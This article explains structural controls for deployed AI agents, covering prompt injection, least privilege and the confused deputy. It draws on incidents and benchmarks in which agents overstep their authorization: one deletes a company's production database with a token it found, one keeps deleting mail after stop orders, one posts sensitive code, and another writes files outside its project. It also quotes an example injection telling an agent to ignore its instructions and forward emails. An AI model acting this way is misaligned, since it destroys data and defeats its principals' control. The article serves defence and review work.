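# Structural controls for deployed AI agents: who owns the objective, which actions are gated, and what counts as the truth

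## What a deployed agent consists of and what makes a control structural

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, over several steps, on someone's behalf. Whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent given the receipts from a business trip can read each photo, look up the company's expense policy and file the claim, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) as a self-directed loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs human input. Companies now use agents to write and run software, manage files and handle email. In May 2026 six cyber-security agencies from five countries issued advice on adopting them, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published as *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of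 agentic artificial intelligence services*.

An agent may misread a request, take a shortcut nobody wanted, or follow text that an attacker planted. Developers make these failures rarer by training and instructing the model, but both methods work only as far as the model complies. A structural control limits what a deployed agent can do, or reveals what it did, whether or not the model complies.

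### One task through the loop

Suppose the owner of a mailbox asks an agent to archive old newsletters. The agent's model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent step by step, and a mailbox agent can run in much the same way.

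The harness first assembles the input: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the owner's request, and the conversation history. In Codex, every item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight it should have. The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request to read or change something outside the model. Here the first call might be a search for newsletters more than a year old. The harness runs the search using a credential, which is a password, access token or similar secret that the mail provider accepts as proof of permission. It appends the resulting list of messages to the input and queries the model again. The model might then produce a call to archive forty of them. This cycle repeats until the model produces a reply with no tool call.

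The model retains nothing between queries in this design, so Codex resends the whole history each time. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the harness eventually replaces the history with a shorter summary, a step Bolin calls compaction. Anything that should outlast the session goes into memory, meaning notes or files that the harness loads later.

The mailbox owner is the agent's principal, a person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and whose instructions it should follow. An employer that deploys the agent is also a principal. The people who wrote the emails are not principals, but their words end up in the same input as the owner's. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, putting text in a document, web page or email that the model mistakes for an instruction. In Anthropic's example, a message in the inbox tells the agent to ignore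 its previous instructions and forward the last ten emails to a stranger. Developers train models to give such text less weight, which helps. But *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) points out that the system prompt, the user's request and the contents of every file still reach one model that cannot reliably tell them apart, and that by default the model's output runs with the user's full authority.

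### The worst-call test

A control is structural if it operates outside the model and would stop, delay or reveal the worst call the model could currently propose.

An agent may request an operation because a tool description recommended it, a retrieved document contained a hidden instruction, or a legitimate user asked for it. According to *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), none of these reasons establishes the authority to run the operation, so a control has to examine the operation itself. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs, the company reports in *How we contain Claude across products*. Because the prompt came from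 the real user, the model's defences had nothing anomalous to catch, but a block on outgoing traffic would still have stopped the transfer.

The worst call an agent can make depends on the tools and credentials it has at that moment. Google offers developers several levels of access to a Gmail mailbox, the widest of which covers reading, sending and permanently deleting all mail. With that access, according to a guide by Qasim Muhammad for the email-software company Nylas, a single request can permanently delete up to 1,000 messages, skipping the trash folder and its 30-day recovery window. An agent that archives newsletters with this access could therefore empty the mailbox in a few requests. The next level down does not allow immediate permanent deletion, so the worst call might instead be forwarding private mail to a stranger.

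Computer security has had a similar but stricter test since 1972, when James Anderson's study for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access a program makes to a resource. The program must be unable to bypass or tamper with the mechanism, which must be simple enough for someone to verify. NIST, the US standards agency, still lists a *general reference monitor concept* in its glossary, covering any mechanism that enforces a constraint. Li and colleagues graded common agent defences on Anderson's three criteria. Rules in the prompt met none of them, while a sandbox (an environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach) met all three. The worst-call test is looser because controls that only slow a bad call or expose it afterwards also pass.

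### Six controls under the test

An instruction in the prompt can fail to control an agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using an agent called OpenClaw to archive old mail in some of her accounts. She asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that the agent started deleting mail anyway, and that she told it twice to stop before running to the computer and killing the processes by hand. Yue had first tried the set-up on a small test inbox. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, the real one was so large that the agent stopped following the instruction, apparently because of compaction. Apart from Yue herself, nothing outside the model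 was in place to stop the deletions.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three models on 200 tasks that tempt a model to use a tool outside its role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to issue a $5,000 refund. With no rule in place, the models picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. A prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others cut the rate to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a separate program removed the forbidden tools from the model's tool list and checked each call again before running it, the rate was zero.

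The middle figures probably overstate the problem for current agents. All three models are small and now old, and Uppala forced them to choose a tool every time. In another run the models were free to decline, and Haiku called no tool for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy, even though only the prompt restrained it. The zero, by contrast, follows from the design and would hold for any model. A model's own suspicion does not reliably stop a call. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that some models stated that the claim behind a call was forged and made the call anyway. In one fully logged run, this happened in 25 of 509 executions. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, held back once they had spotted the forgery.

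Training fails the test too, though it may do the most to keep the worst call rare. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. The second figure is the relevant one for a mailbox that anyone can write to. Anthropic also observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, so better models do not by themselves solve the problem. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a set of experiments on simulated societies of agents, makes the same distinction between rules that limit what agents can do and institutions that work only through agents' dispositions.

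A read-only credential is a structural control because the mail provider's servers refuse a deletion no matter how the request came about. Read-only access would have been enough for Yue's extra inbox, since she had asked only for suggestions. The accounts where she wanted mail archived needed a separate, broader credential. The newsletter agent cannot do its job at all with read-only access.

A control that passes the test on one route may fail it on another. Li and colleagues gave a model a task in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, whose file tool refuses to write outside the project folder. In all five runs, the model used the command line to write the file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, found a similar gap with trade documents. When only the prompt told the model to protect certain fields, their contents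 reached it in 105 of 105 cases, because such an instruction can act only on data already in the input. A filter on the tool call reduced that to 0 of 105, but sensitive values outside the named fields still got through in all 7 cases. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a check's location determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block.

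A cap on spending or actions is structural if something outside the model keeps the count. It limits the total but doesn't check individual calls. An agent capped at fifty deletions an hour can still delete the fifty most important messages in the mailbox, but the owner has time to notice. The cap also has to count the right unit, because Gmail can delete 1,000 messages in one request, and a harness that counts requests would record that as one.

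A second model that reviews each call before it runs is a mixed case. It is outside the agent and can block a call, but it can also err. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code misses about 17% of what the company calls overeager actions. The second model's input also includes text that the agent controls, as Li and colleagues note, so the same trick may work on it. A reviewer like this would probably stop the worst call, but it gives weaker assurance than a read-only credential.

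A log that the agent can edit is not a structural control, because it shows the agent's worst call only if the agent leaves that entry unchanged. The same log would be structural if it were kept on a machine the agent cannot reach.

### Limiting, deciding and finding out

Controls that pass the test either limit what can happen at all, decide about a particular action before it happens, or let people find out afterwards what happened. Lecture slides from UT Austin phrase the first two functions as "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?". OpenAI (2026) uses all three kinds of control when running Codex for its own staff. A sandbox sets the boundary, an approval policy determines what may cross it, and logs record prompts, approvals and tool results for the security team.

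Taking away one of an agent's tools reduces its capacity to act, while adding an approval step reduces its autonomy. The two are easy to confuse because both make an agent feel safer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrates the difference with two examples. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little capacity to act and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has a lot of capacity and little autonomy.

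Controls also affect one another. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84% because far fewer actions needed approval. But isolation can also make monitoring harder. Anthropic runs Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a sealed virtual machine, and corporate security teams found that their software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs after the fact, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. Logs can also fail to reveal an attack. If a poisoned document steers an agent into leaking data, the log contains only a successful, authorized call.

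Most familiar safeguards do one job. Of the mechanisms that Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* lists, sandboxes and rate limits limit the agent, human approval lets a person decide whether it acts, and logging lets people find out what it did. The kill switch is harder to classify because it limits the agent only after somebody has found out that something is wrong, and only if it bypasses the model. Yue's two orders to stop were messages, so they went into the model's input alongside the instruction that had already failed. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model following an instruction.

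A review of a deployed agent comes down to seven questions:

1. Which tools and credentials does the agent have, and what may it do with them?
2. Which objectives are active, and who may change them?
3. What does the agent carry from one step or session to the next?
4. Which of its actions can nobody undo?
5. Who or what decides before those actions run?
6. Which records settle what actually happened?
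7. What brings in a human when nothing looks wrong?

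## Tools and credentials: what an agent can do and what it may do

Developers usually describe what an agent can do by listing its tools. The model reads this list before choosing each call, but the list can be a poor guide to what the agent might do. An agent whose only tool is a command line can do almost anything its user account on the machine permits.

An agent's effective authority is everything it could do with the tools, credentials and network access within its reach, regardless of its instructions. Its authorization scope is what its principal has permitted, which may be far less. For example, the newsletter agent's harness might offer one tool to search mail and another to archive it, both using a credential that also allows permanent deletion. If the harness does not expose the credential to the agent, the agent can archive the wrong messages but cannot delete any. If the agent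 also has a command line on the machine that stores the credential, it can read the credential, call Gmail directly and empty the mailbox. Its authorization scope is the same in both cases, because the owner permitted it only to archive old newsletters.

An agent's effective authority is the set of operations it can perform, and its authorization scope is the set it is permitted to perform. If an agent is permitted to perform an operation but can't, it cannot do part of its job, and somebody will soon complain. An operation it can perform but isn't permitted to is much easier to overlook, because nothing happens until the agent tries it, and only the model's compliance keeps it from trying.

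### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its Cursor coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

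The agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. To do that, it needed an API token, a credential that lets a program send requests to Railway. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation in the account. The agent sent a single volumeDelete request, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production data, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

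When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the guess is plausible because Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in both environments.

The backups seemed to have gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. He blamed Railway for keeping a volume's backups inside the volume. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but that Railway still held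 separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Even so, for more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, the restoration took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in.

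Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced in August 2025 that customers could restore a deleted volume with one click within 48 hours. This covered deletions through the dashboard but not through the API, which programs use. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer discovered this gap. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes having two volumes in conflict, deleting one through volumeDelete, and then realising that it held the production data. The post mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, so Railway staff knew about the gap.

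Railway closed this gap within a week of the PocketOS deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) reports that the 48-hour undo window now covers volume deletions made through the API, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. (The section on irreversibility discusses how far an undo window makes an action reversible.) These changes make the same API call less damaging, but they do not stop an agent from finding a token and making the call.

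Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS had created the broadest kind, though he concedes that Railway's set-up screens did not make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because Railway's *Public API* documentation lists tokens that work across a whole account, in one workspace, or in one environment of one project, but none that is limited to a kind of operation, such as changing domains. A token for the staging environment alone would have kept the agent away from production. But a company usually needs custom domains in production, and a token for that environment might still have let the agent delete the volume there.

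Some readers told Crane that PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access. Information Age quotes Crane's reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it." This is a fair description of the authorization scope, since nobody had permitted the agent to use the token. But the token became part of the agent's effective authority as soon as the agent could read the file. Crane had also configured safety rules, and the agent's explanation quoted one that forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a command in git, a program for tracking versions of code, so the agent would have had to apply the rule by analogy.

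Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, a connector that offers them a fixed set of tools, and writes that with such a set an agent cannot "go rogue". This assumes that the agent can act only through those tools. An agent that also has a command line and a stray token can still do what PocketOS's agent did. The connector's handling of credentials is more useful than its fixed tool list, because its tokens expire soon, cover only the projects the user chooses, and are not stored on disk.

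Removing stray tokens would not prevent every accident of this kind. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when a set-up mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real. The agent used the access Grigorev had given it for the job and erased the live site and a database with years of course data, which he later restored with help from Amazon's support staff.

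### How often agents exceed their scope

Incidents like these show that agents exceed their scope, but not how readily they do so. Two benchmarks from late 2026 tested many agents in situations where exceeding their scope was possible and tempting.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the October benchmark from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what a well-meaning user had asked. Each case is turned into an "authorization contract" that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions that fall outside the authorization. In one contract, a user asks an agent to find out why some code will not compile and to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post from the user's account. In the run the paper describes, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and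 then reported the correct fix. A test that checked only the fix would have counted this as a success.

The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks, called AuthorizationBench, by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure. In every task, the agent was able to take the forbidden action but could also finish by a permitted route. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any proposal outside the contract. The researchers tested four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They ran every model in three harnesses, once with reasoning effort set to low and once with it set to high. That made 24 configurations and, at one run per task, 6,864 runs. Another model judged the logs, and a person who independently judged 100 of them agreed with it on authorization in 97.

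Agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completion did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authorization. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the forbidden action would do direct damage, the rates were 17.9% with damage and 20.8% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

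More reasoning made almost no difference on average (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort), but the effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

Surprisingly, agents exceeded their authorization more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. Ordinary pressure includes a vague instruction, a tempting item next to the one the user asked about, or a permitted route that takes more steps than the forbidden one. In 87 matched pairs, agents exceeded their authorization in 23.5% of runs under such pressure and in 17.6% when the environment contained a prompt injection. Developers may have trained models harder against injections than against overeagerness, though the experiment does not test that explanation. A defence that only detects attacks would miss a large share of these breaches.

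Agents that consulted the user before finishing had a lower breach rate, 14.0% against 21.6%. This association may not be causal, because agents may ask more often in tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real users before anyone reads it as cause and effect. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question to the user and a breach, the agent asked its first question only after the first breach, too late to prevent it. The simulated user also always refused out-of-scope requests, whereas a busy person might approve them.

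Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration, at least one of the three runs contained a breach. If the runs had been independent, each with about the overall breach rate of 19.2%, the figure would have been about 47%. So the breaches cluster, and a configuration that commits a breach on a task once will probably do it again. A few trial runs on an agent's real tasks should therefore show a reviewer a good part of the problem.

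*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the second benchmark, from November. The paper defines authorization drift as an agent expanding its own boundary while it pursues the user's goal, with no attacker involved. The boundary covers which data the agent may access, which tools it may use, how far the task extends and how long it may continue. For instance, a drifting agent asked to draft a follow-up email searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox for extra material, although the contact record it already has is enough.

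Each of the benchmark's 648 tasks can be completed using only permitted calls, but also offers tempting shortcuts. The permitted calls return data containing a remark that makes an unauthorized next step look natural without ordering it. Cao and colleagues tested 13 models in a total of 25,207 runs. A program counted drift by matching tool calls against a list of violations, and a model judged whether the agent had done the task.

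The six models that completed at least 90% of the tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 2.9%, but it completed just 27% of the tasks, so it had few chances to drift. In nearly every model, the most common form of drift was reading more data than the task called for. Some of this drift may have been unavoidable. Although at least one run completed the task without drift in 86% of the tasks analysed, a person who audited 20 tasks found a permitted route that clearly worked in only 14.

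Having the agent write a plan before executing it cut drift sharply in three of the four models tested that way. In one Qwen model, drift fell from 61% to 8%. But the share of its drift-free runs that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from the model doing less.

The benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on whether more capable models overstep more. Cao and colleagues found that models which complete more tasks drift more, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 models. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation across 24 configurations. The difference probably comes from the range of models tested. The November benchmark includes several that struggle to do the tasks at all, whereas nearly all the configurations in AuthorizationBench complete more than 80% of their tasks. Among the six strongest models in the November benchmark, completion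 rates were almost identical (90% to 93%), but drift still varied by 17 percentage points. It seems that a model must be fairly competent to overstep much, and that beyond that point greater competence is a poor predictor of whether it will.

### Why an instruction is not a boundary

Crane concluded from the deletion that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". The argument behind that phrase runs as follows:

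1. Agents sometimes exceed the limits that their principals set.
2. Greater capability and more reasoning do not remove this tendency.
3. Some of the resulting breaches cannot be repaired.
4. So something outside the model must enforce the limits whose breach nobody could repair.

The benchmarks support the first premise less directly than their headline figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues did not list the forbidden actions anywhere the agent could read, and Cao and colleagues based their boundaries on professional norms and the policies of the environment. Agents in these tests therefore mostly crossed limits that a sensible colleague would have inferred from the request. The better evidence on explicit limits is Summer Yue's deleted mail and Uppala's experiment, in which small models sometimes broke a rule stated in the prompt. Together, these results show that agents overstep both kinds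 of limit.

The second premise holds for the models in these studies, although stronger ones have appeared since. The third needs only one example, and the forum post is enough, because nobody can undo the disclosure once strangers have read the code. But the conclusion follows only if we also assume that an outside control can set the limit in the right place without ruining the agent's usefulness.

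Breach rates range from 15.4% to 23.7% across the four models in AuthorizationBench, and training might bring them far lower. A low enough rate would be acceptable for breaches that are easy to repair. For irreparable ones, the number of tasks also matters. An agent that oversteps in one task in a thousand and handles a thousand tasks a week will overstep about once a week. The rate also depends on the harness. Averaged over both effort levels, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorization in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. A company that relied on the lower figure would have to measure it again after every change to the model or the harness.

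Both benchmarks also left the forbidden paths open on purpose. A well-run company would have closed many of them, so its agents would commit fewer breaches, which is a reason not to apply the figures to such a company. This doesn't weaken the argument, which is about what happens when instructions are the only limit. But the benchmarks don't test the assumption about how much useful work is lost to access controls, because neither put a control in place and measured how much the agents still got done.

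The objection about selection is stronger. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped. Cao and colleagues first ran each candidate task eight times with two trial models, and the automatic check passed a task only if at least two of the eight runs drifted. People reviewed the tasks that kept failing the check. Tasks chosen this way cannot show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Cao and colleagues accept this and call their benchmark a stress test. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond the authorization, but their data cannot support that. The first premise still holds, because it requires only that breaches happen, and the incidents show that they also happen outside the laboratory.

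The objection that access rules cannot express intent requires a change to the conclusion. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asked an AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent sent the dates, but also the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human judge thought this went beyond the request, but the AI judge did not. They disagreed even though they could read the whole log, so no token scope could have settled the question beforehand. The same limit applies to the newsletter agent. Google can block it from deleting mail, but Gmail's permissions do not distinguish an old newsletter from a letter the owner wants to keep in view.

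An access rule can enforce limits stated in terms of operations, resources, recipients or amounts, such as "do not delete production volumes" or "send nothing outside the company". Where a breach of such a limit would be irreparable, something outside the model should enforce it. When a limit depends on what the user meant, an access rule can only reduce how much is left to the agent's judgment. For example, an agent without access to customer records cannot put too much of them in an email. For the actions that still require judgment, somebody has to decide on particular ones or check them afterwards.

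### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The usual method for shrinking that area is older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, a principle they called least privilege. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when nobody has bad intentions. In the notation above, least privilege means making E as close to S as possible.

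An ordinary program does the same things every day, so an administrator can work out in advance which privileges it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list them all beforehand. Many developers respond by granting broad access so that the agent is never blocked. The alternative is to start with narrow access and widen it when a legitimate step fails, ideally with credentials that expire after the task. Someone then has to spend time on each failure, and the approach also depends on what the agent does when it is refused access. When PocketOS's agent had a credential that did not work, it went looking for one that did, so a narrow credential offers little protection if the agent can also find a broad one.

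Least privilege concerns how much authority a program has. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a program that had good reason to hold its authority but used it for the wrong party. The program was a compiler at the time-sharing company Tymshare. It had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

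Hardy's compiler served both the company and the user, and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using to open a file. An agent that reads email is in a similar position. It holds the owner's credential and reads text supplied by strangers. If it acts on that text, the mail provider receives a valid request from the owner. Checking the credential does not help because it is genuine. Hardy's remedy was to require whoever requests an operation to supply the authority for it, as a token that both names the file and grants access to it. The user could not have supplied such a token for the billing file.

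PocketOS fits this pattern only in part. No second party tricked the agent, so the deletion was mainly a failure of least privilege. But as with the compiler, authority granted for one purpose was used for another, and the system receiving the request could not distinguish the two uses.

### Taking an inventory of effective authority

Before narrowing an agent's effective authority, a reviewer has to find out what that authority is. It is better to start by logging in to the agent's machine under the agent's own user account and seeing what is there than by reading the tool list or the system prompt.

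A reviewer should first count every secret the agent's account can read, including those the agent has no reason to read. Secrets can be in configuration files, environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start), command histories, old scripts and the saved logins of command-line programs. In one AuthorizationBench run, the user asked for a quarterly target figure that was in the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the running processes and environment variables, searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file. Moving a secret to a place the account can't read is safer than telling the agent to leave it alone.

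The reviewer then has to establish what each secret permits. A secret's name and intended purpose are no guide. Permissions set for people may not apply to tokens. Railway, for example, warns that turning on its access groups, which restrict what staff can see, does not change what a workspace token can reach. Systems may also accept credentials that were not meant for them. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside attack on Railway in October 2026 in which an internal system accepted a credential intended only for builds. If the documentation is unclear, the reviewer can run a test, for instance by creating an empty volume and trying to delete it with the token. Some credentials can also create new ones, and the inventory has to include whatever those could do.

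An agent can use a credential only if it can reach a service that accepts it, so the reviewer should check network routes next. Blocking all outgoing traffic except to a short list of addresses removes many operations at once, but it might not have saved PocketOS's database. Railway's public API uses the same address for staging and production. If the agent needed Railway for its work in staging, the list would have had to include that address, and only a narrower token could have kept the agent out of production. The reviewer should also look for internal services that accept requests from any machine on the same network without a credential, because an agent inside the network has whatever authority those services give to everyone.

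Tools that run arbitrary code undo most other restrictions on the tool list. The command line, for example, let the model in Gemini CLI get around the limits of its file tool. Less obviously, an agent that can only edit files may still be able to run code if it can edit a script that another system runs automatically, such as one that tests and publishes new versions of a program. The agent can then effectively do whatever that system can do, possibly with credentials that never appear on the agent's own machine. For any such tool, the reviewer should assume that the agent can do everything the account running the code can do.

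Many harnesses let an agent start sub-agents for parts of a task, or pass requests to agents that another team runs. A sub-agent with the same credentials as its parent adds nothing to the inventory, but one with broader credentials can become a confused deputy. For example, a research agent with read-only access might be able to ask a deployment agent to clear out old storage. The research agent cannot delete anything itself, but deletion is within its effective authority if the deployment agent complies. Hardy's remedy suggests that the receiving agent should carry out a request with the sender's authority. There is little experimental evidence on how often this goes wrong. Cao and colleagues note that their benchmark leaves out delegated sub-agents and trust between agents, and the runs in AuthorizationBench were too short for long chains of delegation.

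Somebody can then compare the resulting list of operations with what the principal has permitted. For each operation outside that scope, they need to decide whether to remove it, put a check in front of it, or leave it to the model's judgment. Leaving it to the model is often reasonable for something like reading a public calendar. PocketOS never made this decision about deleting its production volume, because nobody there knew the agent could do it.

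## Objectives: which are active, and who may change them

PocketOS's agent decided on its own to delete a volume in order to fix a credential problem. A reviewer could have seen from an inventory of tokens that the deletion was possible. To explain why the agent attempted it, the reviewer would also need to know what the agent's objective was and who could influence that objective.

An active objective is anything that currently steers the agent's choices towards a result, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A goal in a policy document is not active if it never reaches the model. To check whether an objective is active, a reviewer can ask whether the agent would act differently without it.

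### Where objectives enter

Suppose an employer gives the newsletter agent to its staff. Objectives can reach the agent by at least seven routes:

| Where the objective enters | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | Finish a task rather than leave it half done | The model's developer, by retraining |
| The developer's written rules | Be useful to the person asking | The model's developer |
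| The deploying company's prompt | Keep each mailbox under its storage quota | Anyone who can edit the prompt or the code that assembles it |
| The user's request | Archive newsletters more than a year old | The user |
| The agent's own plan | Clear the promotions folder first | The agent |
| A task for a sub-agent | List every sender of bulk mail | The agent that delegates |
| The score for each run | Archive as many messages as possible | Whoever maintains the scoring |

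A reviewer can read the prompt and the request, but can see the effects of training only in the model's behaviour. The four models in AuthorizationBench overstepped at different rates on the same tasks, so something besides the user's request influenced their behaviour.

When an agent plans, it adopts objectives that no person gave it. Most are harmless, such as searching for newsletters in order to archive them. But each intermediate goal can lead to others, as happened at PocketOS, and an agent that saves a plan to memory may keep following it after the task ends.

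A sub-agent usually works from its parent's wording and may never see the user's. If the parent asks for every sender of bulk mail without mentioning that the user only cares about old newsletters, the sub-agent pursues a wider goal than anyone intended. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude addresses the related problem of approvals relayed by other agents. It treats a relayed approval only as a report that somebody approved, unless the agent relaying it had the authority to approve the action itself.

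The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, tells them to pursue only the goals that their instructions entail (OpenAI, 2025). It rules out self-preservation and revenue for OpenAI as ends in themselves. The spec is a target for training, so a reviewer can't take it as evidence that a deployed agent has no other objectives.

### Objectives, constraints, preferences and metrics

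An objective is a result to achieve, such as an inbox free of old newsletters. A constraint rules out some ways of achieving it, such as deleting messages. A preference favors some of the remaining ways over others, such as starting with the oldest mail. A metric is a number computed from the outcome, such as the count of archived messages.

An agent that can't reach its objective without breaking a constraint should stop and report that the task is unfinished. If only a preference stands in the way, the agent should set the preference aside and continue. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models treats the whole code as a constraint. According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, a model must fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Hennis adds that whoever runs a company's service desk should hear about this before users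 do, because a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as Microsoft designed it.

A metric steers nothing as long as people only look at it. It becomes an objective when a developer trains the model on it, or when a company tries out twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. In the second case the score appears nowhere in the agent's input, but it decided what the input contains. (How agents game such scores is a matter for the section on external sources of truth.)

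All of these can reach the model as ordinary text, and little in the text marks which is which. Summer Yue's instruction not to act until she said so was a constraint, and compaction apparently dropped it while keeping the objective it was meant to restrain. A credential can enforce a constraint like that outside the model, but objectives have no equivalent. Software can stop an agent from deleting mail, but it can't make the agent prioritize the right newsletters. An objective therefore always has to go through the model, though people can control who is allowed to write it.

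### Four tests of ownership

An objective owner is the named person or role entitled to set, change and withdraw an objective. An objective has an owner in practice only if it passes four tests:

- Somebody can name the owner.
- Nobody else can change the objective.
- Every change leaves a record of who made it, when, and what the objective was before.
- The objective expires on a set date, or the owner has a working way to withdraw it.

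Exclusive control, like effective authority, depends on who can change the objective, whatever the organisation chart shows. If six engineers can edit the company's prompt, all six can change the objective. So can anyone who can edit the code that assembles the model's input, since that code can add text that appears in no prompt file.

Withdrawing an objective has to work without the model's cooperation. Yue's two orders to stop depended on that cooperation and failed. Microsoft's draft takes a step towards making objectives expire. Hennis reports that, under the draft, autonomous work should have an agreed stopping condition, after which a model may not continue or restart without renewed authorization. But this clause would fail the worst-call test because it also relies on the model to stop itself. Passing the test would take something like a timer in the harness that ends the process.

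The user's request to archive newsletters passes if the harness logs who typed it and the user has a stop button that ends the process. The storage quota may well fail. Someone added it to the prompt, perhaps for a storage plan the company has since dropped, and no one still at the company may remember why. The agent can't own its own plan, because it could then authorise itself. The plan belongs to whoever owns the objective it serves, and it should end when that objective does.

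### Can an objective have two owners?

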